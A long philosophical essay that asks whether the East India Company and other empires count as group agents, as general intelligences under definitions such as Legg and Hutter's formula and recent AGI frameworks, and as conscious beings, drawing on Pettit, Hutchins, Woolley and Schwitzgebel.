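The British Empire is a more doubtful case. Pettit counts the states that govern our societies and represent them abroad as group agents, and the government in London could speak for the empire in negotiations. But most of the empire's subjects never authorised it to speak for them. If acquiescence requires more than not rebelling, the group agent consisted only of the imperial government and its servants, who ruled the other subjects. That agent would have been much smaller than the empire, and we could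 not count all of the subjects' skills as its own.

*Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency* (Townsend 2013) raises a puzzle about how group agents begin. According to Pettit, a set of people becomes a group agent by undertaking to reason as a group, but it is hard to see how they could undertake anything as a group before they were an agent. Ludwig's account of the piano suggests that the founders can take the first step together as separate people, without a group agent. Realists can accept this, but individualists will then ask why any later step needs a group agent if the first did not.

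One reason to attribute thought to a corporation rather than to its members might be that it is unclear which people "the Company" is shorthand for. Pettit says in *The Conversable Responsible Corporation* that whatever a club does, its membership does, but that no class of members can be identified with a corporation in this way. The East India Company's shareholders owned it, its directors managed it, and its clerks and soldiers did most of the work. Few of these people took part in any given decision.

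Ludwig's *Do corporations have minds of their own?* (2017) explains corporations in terms of roles. A role exists because people collectively accept that whoever holds it has a certain function, much as a banknote is money because people accept it as money. The holder carries out that function by making their own decisions. On this account, "the Company decided" means that people in the relevant roles did what those roles empowered them to do. When John Stuart Mill left East India House, someone else could draft despatches because people still accepted the office, not because a corporate mind persisted.

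The individualist account explains well how an organisation can outlast its staff. Realists will say that it leaves out why the staff kept pursuing the same policy. If the Company's officials opposed further conquest for decades because they had inherited instructions to do so, a historian has to mention the instructions as well as the officials. An individualist can reply that the instructions are a text that one person after another chose to obey. The two sides can agree on everything that happened and still disagree about this. Pettit's criteria cannot settle the disagreement, because an individualist can describe each of the five elements as something the members do.

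### Navigating a ship

The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied thinking in a group for his book *Cognition in the Wild* (1995). He observed the navigation team of an American naval ship that he called the *Palau*. Close to land, the team had to work out the ship's position every few minutes. A sailor on each side of the ship sighted landmarks through a telescopic instrument and read off their compass bearings. They reported the bearings by telephone to a colleague, who logged them. Another sailor, the plotter, drew each bearing as a line on a chart, and the ship was where the lines crossed. Three lines rarely meet at exactly one point, and the size of the triangle between them showed how far to trust the result. The plotter then estimated where the ship would be next, and the team chose landmarks for the following round.

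Hutchins described all this as a computation. The direction of a lighthouse began as a view through a telescope, became a spoken number and then a written one, and ended as a pencil line. With the chart and instruments, the sailors could solve a problem in geometry more simply, by reading numbers and drawing lines. What the team could work out therefore depended on how its people and tools were organised, as well as on how clever the sailors were.

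During one approach to harbour, the ship's gyrocompass failed, and the team had to do several extra sums for each bearing. After some confusion, the sailors settled into an efficient way of sharing the arithmetic. Hutchins found that nobody had planned the new arrangement as a whole. It emerged as each sailor adjusted to what the others were doing.

Ludwig's discussion of a similar case gives a reason to doubt that the team learned something its members did not. In that case, 106 people in 18 groups played an online guessing game. In each round, every player chose a number, and the group tried to make its total match a hidden target. Over time some players began to react strongly to the feedback while others hardly changed their numbers, and the groups improved. Ludwig says that if the players were not individually trying to improve, their groups got better at the game without learning how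 to play it better. Requiring the members to try seems too strict as a general rule, because a person can learn to play the piano even though none of their neurons is trying to improve. But the pianist is trying, and Ludwig can reply that nobody has shown that the navigation team was trying to do anything beyond what its sailors were trying to do.

Hutchins also drew the boundaries between cognitive systems where the density of interaction drops sharply. By this test, the *Palau*'s navigators and their instruments plausibly formed one system. The East India Company looks like at least two, one in London and one in Calcutta, because letters between them took so long.

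A group can be one system without having a mind. Rupert (2019), in *Group Minds and Natural Kinds*, treats group minds as a question for the philosophy of science, and asks what makes a state cognitive and what evidence would show that a group has such states. To apply this approach to the *Palau*, we need to look for a state of the whole team that explains something the sailors' beliefs, the log and the chart do not. Such a state is hard to find, since the plotter knew where the ship was. The study is strong evidence that people and instruments can carry out a computation together, but weaker evidence that the team itself could think.

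Individualists can add that the log, like the Company's files, meant nothing until somebody read it. Ludwig requires a thinker's states to represent the world in their own right, not because somebody interprets them. In a related objection to Schwitzgebel's paper on the United States, the philosopher Fred Dretske argued that a nation's representations depend on the conscious states of people. Schwitzgebel replies that these people are parts of the nation, whereas the people who read a thermometer are not parts of the thermometer. If the sailor who reads the log is part of the system, the system needs no outsider to interpret it. This removes one reason for denying that groups have beliefs, but an individualist can still say that only the sailor understands the log.

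### Members' abilities and their relations

David Chalmers suggested another difference between nations and brains to Schwitzgebel, without endorsing it. A nation's complex abilities may come mostly from the abilities of its people, and only slightly from the relations between them. A single neuron can do very little, so a brain's abilities must come largely from how its neurons are connected. Chalmers offered this as a possible reason to think the United States isn't conscious, but one could also use it to deny that a nation thinks.

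To show the appeal of the idea, Schwitzgebel imagines an alien that looks like a woolly mammoth but is controlled by two small people who live in its hump and talk to each other constantly. Almost everything clever about the mammoth is due to one or other of them, so it is plausible that the mammoth has no mind of its own. An empire might be like this on a larger scale.

Schwitzgebel replies that the objection needs two claims he doubts. The first is that the United States has no relevant abilities that come mainly from how its people interact, which would take a great deal of evidence to establish. The second is that no conscious being could get its relevant abilities mainly from its subsystems. But a rabbit's ability to spot a snake may come largely from its visual subsystems, which pass the result to the rest of the animal. Some theories of human consciousness also say that specialised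 subsystems do most of the processing and compete to spread their results through the brain. And the United States has some 300 million people who exchange enormous amounts of information, so our intuitions about a mammoth with two drivers may not apply to it.

The reply refutes a general rule that a mind cannot have capable parts. However, the rabbit's visual system can detect a snake but cannot weigh up whether to run or stay hidden, whereas a director of the East India Company could do by himself every kind of reasoning that went into a despatch. He could not follow thousands of matters at once, or remember how his predecessors had dealt with them. The Company could do both, partly because it had so many staff and partly because of how it arranged their work and kept their papers.

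The relations between members can also determine what a group decides. The three directors in the voting case annex the neighbouring state if they vote on the premises but not if they vote on the conclusion, although their opinions and abilities are the same either way. We cannot explain the difference by describing the directors one at a time. Individualists can accept this, because the directors follow the voting rule together, just as the movers lift the piano together.

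## Whether an empire meets the definitions of general intelligence

Even if an organisation's decisions are its own, it may not be generally intelligent. It may be good at too few things, or too slow and inconsistent to be good at many. Computer scientists have proposed several ways to define and measure general intelligence in machines. These weren't designed for empires, but they mostly don't depend on what a system is made of, so we can apply them to the East India Company.

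### A formula for intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter give the most abstract definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turn this into a formula for an agent's universal intelligence, Υ:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ in a very large set. The terms mean the following:

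- π is the agent, which can be any rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- μ is an environment. On each turn it sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. The set includes every environment that a computer could simulate, as long as its rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
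- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so simple environments count for more than complex ones.

In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads. An agent that always guesses one does well if the coins are fair. A more intelligent agent notices when they are biased and changes its guess.

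The formula does not depend on what the agent is made of. Legg and Hutter allow π to be a human pressing buttons on a keyboard, and their measure does not consider whether an agent's internal workings look intelligent. A court of directors that reads the history of the game, argues about it and votes on the next action would also count as an agent. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013), a thesis on testing groups of machines, explains that the measure is called universal because it can apply to humans, animals and machines.

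The formula also has no term for time. The agent and the environment take turns, and the agent can take as long as it needs. Legg and Hutter call resource limits "superfluous, or wrong" in a definition of intelligence. If such limits are unavoidable, every agent is already subject to them. If they are not, it would be odd to deny that an immensely powerful machine was intelligent just because it used a lot of resources. We also wouldn't think a rat with human abilities was more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

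Suppose there are only three environments, with made-up rewards in each for a person and for a large, slow organisation.

| Environment | Length of program | Weight | Person's reward | Organisation's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting a repeating pattern | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Keeping accounts | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Running a trading network | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.3125 | 0.375 |

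The organisation has the higher total because it matches the person at the easy task and does better at the other two. If each answer in the pattern game had to arrive within an hour, the person's total would stay the same, but the organisation would miss every deadline and lose the 0.225 it earned in that game. Its total would fall to 0.15, less than half the person's.

A critic of organisations could get a similar result without changing the formula, by counting every second as a turn. An organisation that took ten months to answer would then do nothing for about 26 million turns. That would be harmless in an environment where little happens but disastrous in a battle. Whether slowness counts against an empire therefore depends on how we describe the environments, which the formula does not specify.

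The example also favours the organisation by making the program for a trading network only two bits longer than the program for a repeating pattern. A realistic network would need a far longer program, and a hundred extra bits would already cut its weight by a factor of about 10 to the power of 30. The thesis notes that the simplest problems get a very high weight. Most of an empire's score would therefore come from games that one person can play about as well as a committee, and its skill at governing provinces would add almost nothing. Nobody can work out the actual scores, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter are not sure how well a human would do.

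### The Company takes the tests

Other definitions are more like ordinary exams. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) grades systems by what they can do, whatever process they use. A "competent" AGI performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. A "virtuoso" reaches the 99th percentile of skilled adults, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

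The East India Company employed accountants, lawyers, translators, surveyors, surgeons and botanists. Compared with skilled adults of its time, it was probably at least competent at most of the cognitive work that anyone then did. Morris and colleagues also count what a system could do, so the Company would get credit for tasks it never attempted but could have hired someone to perform. The test is therefore rather easy for a rich organisation, which can reach the 99th percentile in almost any subject by hiring someone who already performs at that level. This argument will not persuade anyone who doubts that members' abilities belong to the group.

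Morris and colleagues also want to test whether a system can learn new skills, understand other minds and recognise when it needs help. The Company learned to collect taxes, and when it ran short of money in 1772 it asked the British government for a loan. It was worse at knowing its own state, since the directors often didn't find out what their governors had done until months later.

Morris and colleagues list Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for pay, as "General Non-AI" in their table of examples. They accept that a crowd of workers is general but do not call it AI. An empire might belong in the same category, and would then fail to be an AGI only because it is not artificial in their sense. However, Mechanical Turk is a poor guide to organisations because it is a market whose workers share no aims.

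*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AI to match or exceed the range and skill of one well-educated adult. It takes ten domains from a leading psychological theory of human abilities, weights each at 10 per cent, and counts a system that scores 100 per cent as an AGI. It explicitly does not require the combined knowledge of all educated people, because its purpose is to define human-level AI, not "economy-level AI". This limits how much a candidate has to know but does not exclude groups as candidates.

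Some of the domains suit a collective much better than others:

| Domain | Example | How well it suits the Company |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Facts about science and history | Well, because members can pool what they know |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and composing a long text | Well, as its despatches show |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, calculus | Well, because people can divide the work and check it |
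| On-the-spot reasoning | Planning; inferring a rule from feedback | Well for planning, badly for quick feedback |
| Working memory | Repeating a short list of digits | Presupposes one mind |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling a text exactly after a delay | Very well, because it kept an archive |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Rapidly producing words or ideas | Accurate but slow |
| Visual processing | Recognising a facial expression | One member has to do it |
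| Auditory processing | Keeping time with a beat | One member has to do it |
| Speed | Reacting to a single signal | Presupposes one mind |

The Company's score depends on who takes the test. If it could send a few well-educated clerks, it would score close to 100 per cent, but so would a few well-educated friends. If every answer had to pass through the committees and the Court of Directors, the Company would score zero for speed and so could not reach 100 per cent. Neither procedure seems right. We don't require a person's whole brain to deliberate before she catches a ball, but we do expect the catching to be connected with her other aims.

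The total can also hide uneven performance because it is a plain average across the domains, as *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) explains. With full marks in six domains and none in the other four, the Company would score 60 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues gave the language model GPT-5 a similar total of 57 per cent in 2025, but its marks were spread very differently across the domains. GPT-5 got no marks for storing new long-term memories, the domain in which the Company would have done best.

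According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), definitions of this kind leave out autonomous agency. A system could therefore meet them without pursuing any goals of its own. A pool of educated people with no common purpose could meet them, as long as somebody collected their answers. Meeting the definitions would show that an empire had enough ability available to it, but we would still need List's conditions to decide whether the empire was an agent.

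Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, give organisations a better chance of qualifying. They also test ten abilities, including attention, planning and understanding social situations, and compare a system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. But they recommend measuring response speed separately, because speed depends partly on hardware and networks. They judge the whole system, including any built-in tools, and point out that brains have specialised modules too.

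The detailed list still includes some abilities that suit an organisation and others that suit an animal. An office can use a calendar to remember to do something at a set time, and an archive can discard outdated information. Combining the sight and sound of an event is natural for an animal but awkward for an organisation in which one official saw the event and another heard it.

Burnell and colleagues add that the people in the comparison should have the same tools as the AI. If the Company's clerks and archive count as its tools, its human rival should have clerks and an archive too. But that rival would be running another company, so the test would no longer compare an organisation with a person. If we count the clerks as parts of the Company instead, the person competes alone and probably loses in most subjects.

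The British Empire would have been hard to test, because it is unclear who should have answered on its behalf. If the government in London had answered, the result would have applied to that government rather than to the whole Empire.

### Organisations and superintelligence

Some writers think that large organisations already exceed human intelligence. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes systems that think faster than we do, systems that think better, and systems that combine many smaller intellects. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues report that he treats firms, academic communities, countries and even humankind as ways of increasing our collective ability to solve problems. But he calls a combination of intellects a collective superintelligence only if it vastly outperforms every existing cognitive system across many general fields. No current organisation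 can meet this definition, because it is itself one of those existing systems.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, 2026) also uses organisations as a yardstick. It defines an AGI as a system that is about as good as the median human at most cognitive tasks. An artificial superintelligence (ASI) must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and it should need perhaps a tenth of the time. The paper compares such a group to a large corporation or a whole research field.

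On this scale, an ideally organised corporation would be well above AGI and just below ASI. But Genewein and colleagues mean the best that a group could achieve, even by relying entirely on its best member. Real organisations often do worse, since a committee can overrule the one person who is right.

How much an organisation gains from its size depends on the task. SpaceX can design a better rocket than any single engineer because specialists can work separately on engines, structures and electronics, then fit the results together. The East India Company could likewise govern many districts at once by dividing the work. Other tasks are hard to divide. A company that had to win at StarCraft, a fast strategy computer game, would do best to hire an excellent player and let her play alone. For tasks like this, hiring can bring a company up to the level of the best person available but no further.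 That remains true even though the example dates from when people still beat computers at StarCraft, before the program AlphaStar reached the game's top league in 2019.

When a problem can't be split into parts, a group can still ask each member for a solution and choose the best one. Suppose the quality of people's ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The best idea from ten people will average about 115, from a hundred people about 125, and from a thousand about 132. If the Company had consulted all 93.7 million of its subjects, the best idea would have averaged only about 157.

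Even this assumes that people's ideas are independent and that someone can pick out the best one. People with the same training tend to make the same mistakes, and those in charge may not recognise an idea that is better than their own. In the second game of the program AlphaGo's 2016 Go match against Lee Sedol, expert commentators at first thought its 37th move was a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win, but a committee of experts would probably have rejected it.

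A chess game in 1999 came close to testing this. Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, played over the internet against anyone who wanted to join, and more than 50,000 people did. They usually had a day to discuss each move before voting. Several strong young players advised them, including Irina Krush, whose recommendations they followed for most of the game. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, but he found the game exceptionally hard. On move 58, Krush's advice arrived too late, and the voters chose a different move. They resigned soon afterwards.

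Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of superhuman AI, has cited this game as evidence that many weaker minds do not simply add up to a stronger one. That seems right, though one game is weak evidence. But Kasparov was the strongest player in the world, and nearly all the voters would have lost to him quickly on their own. Together they played far better than the median human, the standard for AGI, though they depended heavily on Krush and on having a day for each move. The game is therefore evidence against a crowd being superintelligent, but not against a crowd reaching human level.

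### Speed and coherence

We can measure speed by how much work a system finishes in a year, or by how long it takes to respond to one event. The East India Company did very well by the first measure but very badly by the second, because an exchange of letters took ten months. An organisation cannot respond faster than the slowest person it has to consult, so adding staff helps it finish more work but rarely shortens its response time.

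Better technology can shorten the delay. By the 1870s, after the Company had lost India, a telegraph message could travel from London to Calcutta in hours. The imperial government could then respond much faster, but this alone did not make it more intelligent by Legg and Hutter's measure, which counts turns rather than time. Burnell and colleagues are more realistic when they point out that a correct answer may be useless if it comes too late.

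Before the telegraph, the Company let its governors act first and explain later, which made it faster but less coherent. Empires with slow communications generally must either have officials wait for instructions and act late, or delegate decisions and risk having officials work against each other.

Genewein and colleagues expect organisations made up of AI systems to have less of this problem. Large organisations need many layers of managers because people exchange information slowly. An AI chief executive might be able to talk to every employee directly, though trials of AI-staffed firms do not yet show that this works well. If it does, an automated company could resemble a single agent much more closely than the East India Company did.

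*The UFAI among us*, a forum post that describes corporations as "unfriendly" AIs with human components, makes a similar complaint about hierarchies. According to the post, corporations pass information down well but are poor at passing it up, and even worse at combining many small hints from their staff. Commenters disagree about whether corporations can improve themselves quickly. One says they plainly cannot. Another replies that a modern firm sent back to the 1950s, with only that era's technology, would soon outmanoeuvre its rivals. If so, organisations do become better at improving themselves, but over decades, and by copying one another as much as by their own efforts.

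There is less evidence about coherence. In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein ran a small survey in which some people ranked animals, humans, AI models and organisations by intelligence, and others ranked them by how coherently they pursue their goals. Those judged more intelligent tended to be judged less coherent, and this was also true among the organisations. But the survey measured opinions, and people may see more inconsistency in an organisation simply because they know more about it or because it does more things.

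Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues later measured incoherence directly in AI models. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), they gave models the same problems repeatedly and separated consistent errors from random ones. The longer the models reasoned, the more of their errors were random. Larger models were more coherent on easy problems, but not reliably on hard ones. Nobody can run an empire repeatedly from the same starting point, so we have no comparable result for empires.

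However, we can give the same case to different members of an organisation. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe an insurance company whose underwriters independently set premiums for identical customers. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10 per cent, but the typical difference was 55 per cent. The premium therefore depended largely on which underwriter handled the case. A firm like this can still make a profit, because many of the errors are small compared with its whole business. But its judgement of a case is less consistent than we would expect from one careful person.

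None of these definitions of AGI requires perfect coherence, and people are not perfectly coherent either. In Legg and Hutter's formula, inconsistency matters only if it lowers the agent's reward. An organisation whose departments disagree can still score well if their mistakes are independent and somebody corrects them, but not if the departments undo one another's work.

### Experiments on small groups

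Psychologists have tested whether groups have anything like general intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists explain this with a general factor. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Anita Woolley and colleagues looked for a similar factor in groups. They had 699 people work in groups of two to five on puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiations over limited resources.

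Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. In each of the two studies, a single factor accounted for over 40 per cent of the differences in performance. In the first study, this factor also predicted how well groups played draughts against a computer, with a correlation of 0.52, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is none.

Surprisingly, having clever members did not help a group much. The factor correlated at only 0.15 with the members' average intelligence and 0.19 with the cleverest member's. It correlated more strongly, at 0.26, with how well members could read emotions from photographs of eyes. Groups in which a few people did most of the talking did worse.

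Other psychologists have challenged these findings. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta ran three studies with 312 people in total and found that individual intelligence accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups. They did not find the expected benefit from taking turns in conversation. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed earlier data and concluded that the data gave little support to a single general factor.

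Christoph Riedl and colleagues replied in 2021 with a much larger analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, which combined 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, which predicted performance on further tasks. Individual skill mattered, but how well members worked together mattered more. This is the best evidence available that some groups are generally better than others, and that abler members are not the only reason. It is not wholly independent of the original work, because the two papers share authors, including Woolley.

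The factor describes differences between groups, so it does not show that groups are more intelligent than individuals. A set of groups could have a strong general factor even if every group did worse than its best member. The factor also does not show that a group thinks, because it may only reflect that some sets of people cooperate better than others.

A group of five people in a room is also very different from the East India Company. The groups in these experiments met for a few hours, and every member could hear every other. In an empire, few members ever meet, and most have no say in what it does. Equal turns in conversation cannot explain the intelligence of an organisation with thousands of officials, unless committees and reports have much the same effect. The experiments do suggest that we should not estimate an empire's intelligence by adding up the intelligence of its people,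 but they give no reason to think that an empire is more or less intelligent than a well-run committee.

### Is all intelligence social?

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) reject the contrast between individual and collective intelligence. They argue that human intelligence is already a property of groups, so it is unclear what "human-level" means. This argument has some merit, since the well-educated adult in the tests calculates with numerals she did not invent and knows history that other people wrote down. Genewein and colleagues observe that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had had to spend his days farming.

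Evans and colleagues see language, writing, law and bureaucracy as earlier "intelligence explosions", each of which let larger groups think as a unit. They say that corporations and states already act with a collective agency that no member fully controls. Their example is an imagined Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the system did for the economy. They write that the system was "functionally more intelligent than he was".

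A system of accounts may manage grain better than a scribe, but the scribe could also cook, bargain, tell stories and bring up children. A system that does one job better than a person is more like a chess computer than an AGI. Einstein depended on farmers, so he needed a society in order to think, but it doesn't follow that the society worked out general relativity.

Evans and colleagues also found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce something like a debate between different points of view while they work on a problem. Models rewarded only for correct answers do this more, and the researchers report that it helps explain the models' accuracy. This is good evidence that argument improves reasoning, but weaker evidence about empires. The points of view in a model share one network and interact almost at once, whereas messages between the East India Company's officials took months,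 and the officials often had careers to protect.

In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, Petter Holme, a network scientist who admires Evans's work, objects that people in groups also make one another more stupid. He suggests that collective intelligence may have brought us to our present state of knowledge, but that collective stupidity now cancels out any further gains. He cites the diminishing returns from scientific research. He also thinks we should stop arguing from analogies between AI and human society, although he admits to using one himself.

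Holme does not claim to know that the two forces balance, and diminishing returns in science could have other causes, such as the remaining problems being harder. Recent AI proofs of long-open conjectures also make it less likely that AI will stop where human knowledge does. But his objection undermines any argument that infers a society's intelligence directly from its achievements. We tend to remember societies' successes, and a fair measure would also count their failures.

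The Company had some terrible failures. In 1770 a famine struck Bengal, and Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, estimated that it killed at least a third of the inhabitants. He also reported that the Company collected more revenue in 1771 than in 1768, before the famine. If the Company's goal was revenue in 1771, it succeeded in very difficult circumstances, but if it wanted revenue for decades, it had gravely damaged the province that paid for its army.

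Legg and Hutter's formula adds up rewards over the whole future, so the second kind of failure would lower the Company's score. Pursuing revenue while people starved would not, because the formula measures how well an agent achieves its goals, whatever they are. As Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out, we could instead count the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing as part of intelligence. By that standard, the famine is evidence against the Company's intelligence as well as its morals, even though many of the people who worked for it could see what was wrong.

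## Whether general intelligence requires consciousness

The tests of general intelligence that we applied to the East India Company measure what a system can do, not whether it has experiences. By those tests, an empire without experiences could still be an AGI. A critic who excludes empires because they lack experiences must also claim that general intelligence requires them.

If general intelligence requires experience, then any evidence that the Company was generally intelligent is also evidence that it had experiences. So the critic needs separate grounds for thinking that empires feel nothing.

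### Awareness and experience

Part of the difficulty is that "conscious" can refer to awareness or to experience. List (2018), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, separates the two. A system is aware of a fact if it has the information and can report it and act on it. List means it literally when he says that the FBI can be aware of a clue in this sense, that a company can turn its attention to a scandal, and that his university has an equivalent of sleep. During vacations the university closes its offices, its email servers send automatic replies, and it "wakes up" only for an emergency.

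We can test for awareness by watching what a system does, but we have no such test for experience. Following the philosopher David Chalmers, List points out that we can imagine, without contradiction, what philosophers call a zombie, a being that works exactly as a person does but has no experiences. The example shows that intelligence and experience are different concepts, but not that one ever occurs without the other. We can also imagine a stone falling upwards, which the laws of nature rule out. It may likewise be a law of nature that anything intelligent enough has experiences, though nobody has found such a law.

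### Understanding and goals

Searle used a thought experiment to support his claim that running a program is not enough for understanding, and others have used it to link understanding with experience. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes in the book, copies out the shapes it prescribes and passes them back. He does everything a computer does when it runs a program, and his answers are as good as a Chinese speaker's, but he understands none of them.

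The usual answer to the Chinese room argument is that the whole system might understand Chinese even though the man does not. Pereira (2017), in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, compares the man to a neuron, which fires without understanding the overall picture. A person is conscious despite this, so we can't tell from the man's ignorance whether the room is conscious.

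*Machine Consciousness as Pseudoscience* (2024) defends Searle by claiming that there is no understanding without qualia, the felt qualities of experience. It also argues that we should assume no algorithm produces consciousness until someone shows otherwise, because that hypothesis is simpler than the hypothesis that some do. But the hypothesis that nobody else's brain produces consciousness is simpler still, and hardly anyone accepts it. The claim about qualia is more plausible, since people often feel something when they grasp an idea. Yet we test whether a pupil understands long division by setting her new problems, not by asking how it feels. A defender of Searle can reply that we rely on such tests only because we already assume that the pupil is conscious.

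The clerk in Searle's room follows a rulebook to answer letters he cannot read, so the argument does not transfer directly to the East India Company, whose clerks could read. Mill understood the despatches he drafted and had experiences while he drafted them. If understanding requires experience, both were present in East India House, but the understanding may have been only Mill's and not the Company's. This is the individualist's question, and it would arise even if understanding had nothing to do with experience.

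The critic makes a similar claim about goals. Someone who wants tea is pleased to get it and annoyed to find the tin empty. The critic says that nothing pleased or annoyed the Company, so it only behaved as if it had goals. But people also pursue goals they do not feel. In one of Schwitzgebel's examples, a speaker's wish to impress colleagues shapes a whole talk without being part of the speaker's moment-to-moment experience. The critic could make the weaker claim that only a being that feels other things can have an unfelt goal. That would still exclude an unfeeling empire, but it needs a separate argument, because the example removes the most obvious reason to believe it.

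### The case for a conscious United States

Schwitzgebel doubts that critics can simply assume an empire has no experience. He argues that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious, meaning that it has a stream of experience in addition to those of its people. Materialism is the view that minds are wholly material, so that what makes us conscious is how our matter is organised.

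The argument starts with rabbits, which most materialists accept are conscious. It says materialists should also accept that intelligent aliens could be conscious, even if an alien's brain were spread over detachable limbs or consisted of millions of insects. They then cannot deny that the United States is conscious on the grounds that its parts are scattered or that each part is an animal. The country also doesn't have to be clever to be conscious, since rabbits are not clever.

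Schwitzgebel then compares the amount of information that passes between neurons in a brain with the amount that passes between people in the United States:

- **Brain:** 10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections each = 10¹⁴ connections
- **United States:** 3 × 10⁸ people × 10⁸ light receptors in an eye ÷ 300 = 10¹⁴ connections

The second line of reasoning counts what people see as information received from other people. Most Americans spend most of their time in surroundings made by people, but Schwitzgebel cautiously counts only one three-hundredth of what they see. He adds that if one American in 300 is watching internet video at a million bits per second, the video alone carries 10¹² bits per second between people. A mouse has fewer than 10⁸ neurons, so consciousness may require far less than a human brain.

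The sum overstates the country's total, because a human eye has about 100 million receptors but sends their signals to the brain along only about a million nerve fibres. Counting the fibres instead would reduce the total a hundredfold. More seriously, the sum does not measure how well a country is connected. For the 93.7 million people the Company ruled in 1833, it gives about 3 × 10¹³, almost a third of the figure for a brain. It would give the same result if they had all lived in isolated villages with no common government, because what people see is mostly the work of their neighbours.

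Schwitzgebel accepts that a download would not be conscious, however large it was, because consciousness presumably requires a system to use information to pursue goals and monitor itself. He thinks the United States does both. Its army goes around a mountain instead of crashing into it. The country watches for asteroids, counts its people in a census and announces its positions on foreign affairs. He asks whether this shows less coordination or intelligence than a hamster does. The British Empire also took censuses, negotiated with rivals and moved armies around mountains, so the argument would apply to it too, though its slower communications made it a weaker candidate for consciousness.

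Schwitzgebel considers three ways for a materialist to avoid concluding that the United States is conscious. One is to deny that anybody is conscious. Another is to hold that consciousness is very rare, for instance because it requires language, but this would exclude dogs and babies, and the United States arguably uses language anyway. The third is to require neurons clumped together as ours are, which would exclude the aliens. Schwitzgebel is unsure whether he has given grounds for believing that the United States is conscious, a challenge to materialists to find a better theory, or a reason to distrust all general theories of consciousness.

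### Dretske, Dennett and Clark

Dretske thought that a conscious being's representations must be natural, not conventional like a thermometer's, and that a nation's representations are conventional because they depend on people. Schwitzgebel replies that these people are parts of the nation. He also argues that the official American position on Iran's nuclear programme should count as natural enough, because it arises from within the country and belongs to the country as a whole. But it is not clear that a position adopted by a few officials belongs to the whole country in the way that a person's belief belongs to the whole person.

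Daniel Dennett raised a practical objection, telling Schwitzgebel that calling the United States conscious is misleading rather than simply false, because its behaviour is so much poorer than ours and its organisation so different that people would draw the wrong conclusions. Schwitzgebel replies that the country does more things than any individual does, and that we can avoid those conclusions by being careful. An angry country can denounce an offender and enforce an embargo, even though it cannot feel blood rush to its head, and we need not claim to know what enforcing an embargo feels like. But the more features of human anger we exclude, the less we are saying when we call the country angry, and Dennett could fairly ask what the description still tells us.

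The philosopher Andy Clark has argued that consciousness depends on groups of neurons firing together with very precise timing. No empire has anything like that. Schwitzgebel thinks Clark may be right about animals on Earth, but doubts that this is a rule for every possible mind. If we met planet-sized aliens whose thoughts took hours to cross their brains but who otherwise behaved much as we do, he would see no good reason to call them unconscious. This reply applies to slow systems only if they behave like us at their own pace, and an empire whose governors start wars before their instructions arrive may not.

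### Conscious beings inside conscious beings

Some philosophers accept an anti-nesting principle, under which a conscious being cannot have other conscious beings as parts. This principle would rule out a conscious United States, because Americans are conscious.

Hilary Putnam, an early functionalist, adopted such a rule in the 1960s, stipulating that nothing capable of feeling pain can be divided into parts that are separately capable of feeling pain. Schwitzgebel says Putnam's only reason was to avoid treating a swarm of bees as a single thing that feels pain. In Block's counterexample, tiny conscious creatures enter your brain, and each decides to do the work of one neuron. You would go on talking and acting as before, but by Putnam's rule you would no longer be conscious.

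The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory ties consciousness to how unified a system is. Under its exclusion postulate, when one unified system lies inside another, only the more integrated of the two is conscious. Schwitzgebel objects that a large enough election, with enough questions on the ballot, might become more integrated than a human brain. According to the theory, all the voters would then suddenly lose consciousness, though nobody would notice any change in them, and a single extra postal vote could trigger this. No real election comes close to that level of integration, so a supporter of the theory could accept the result as strange but harmless.

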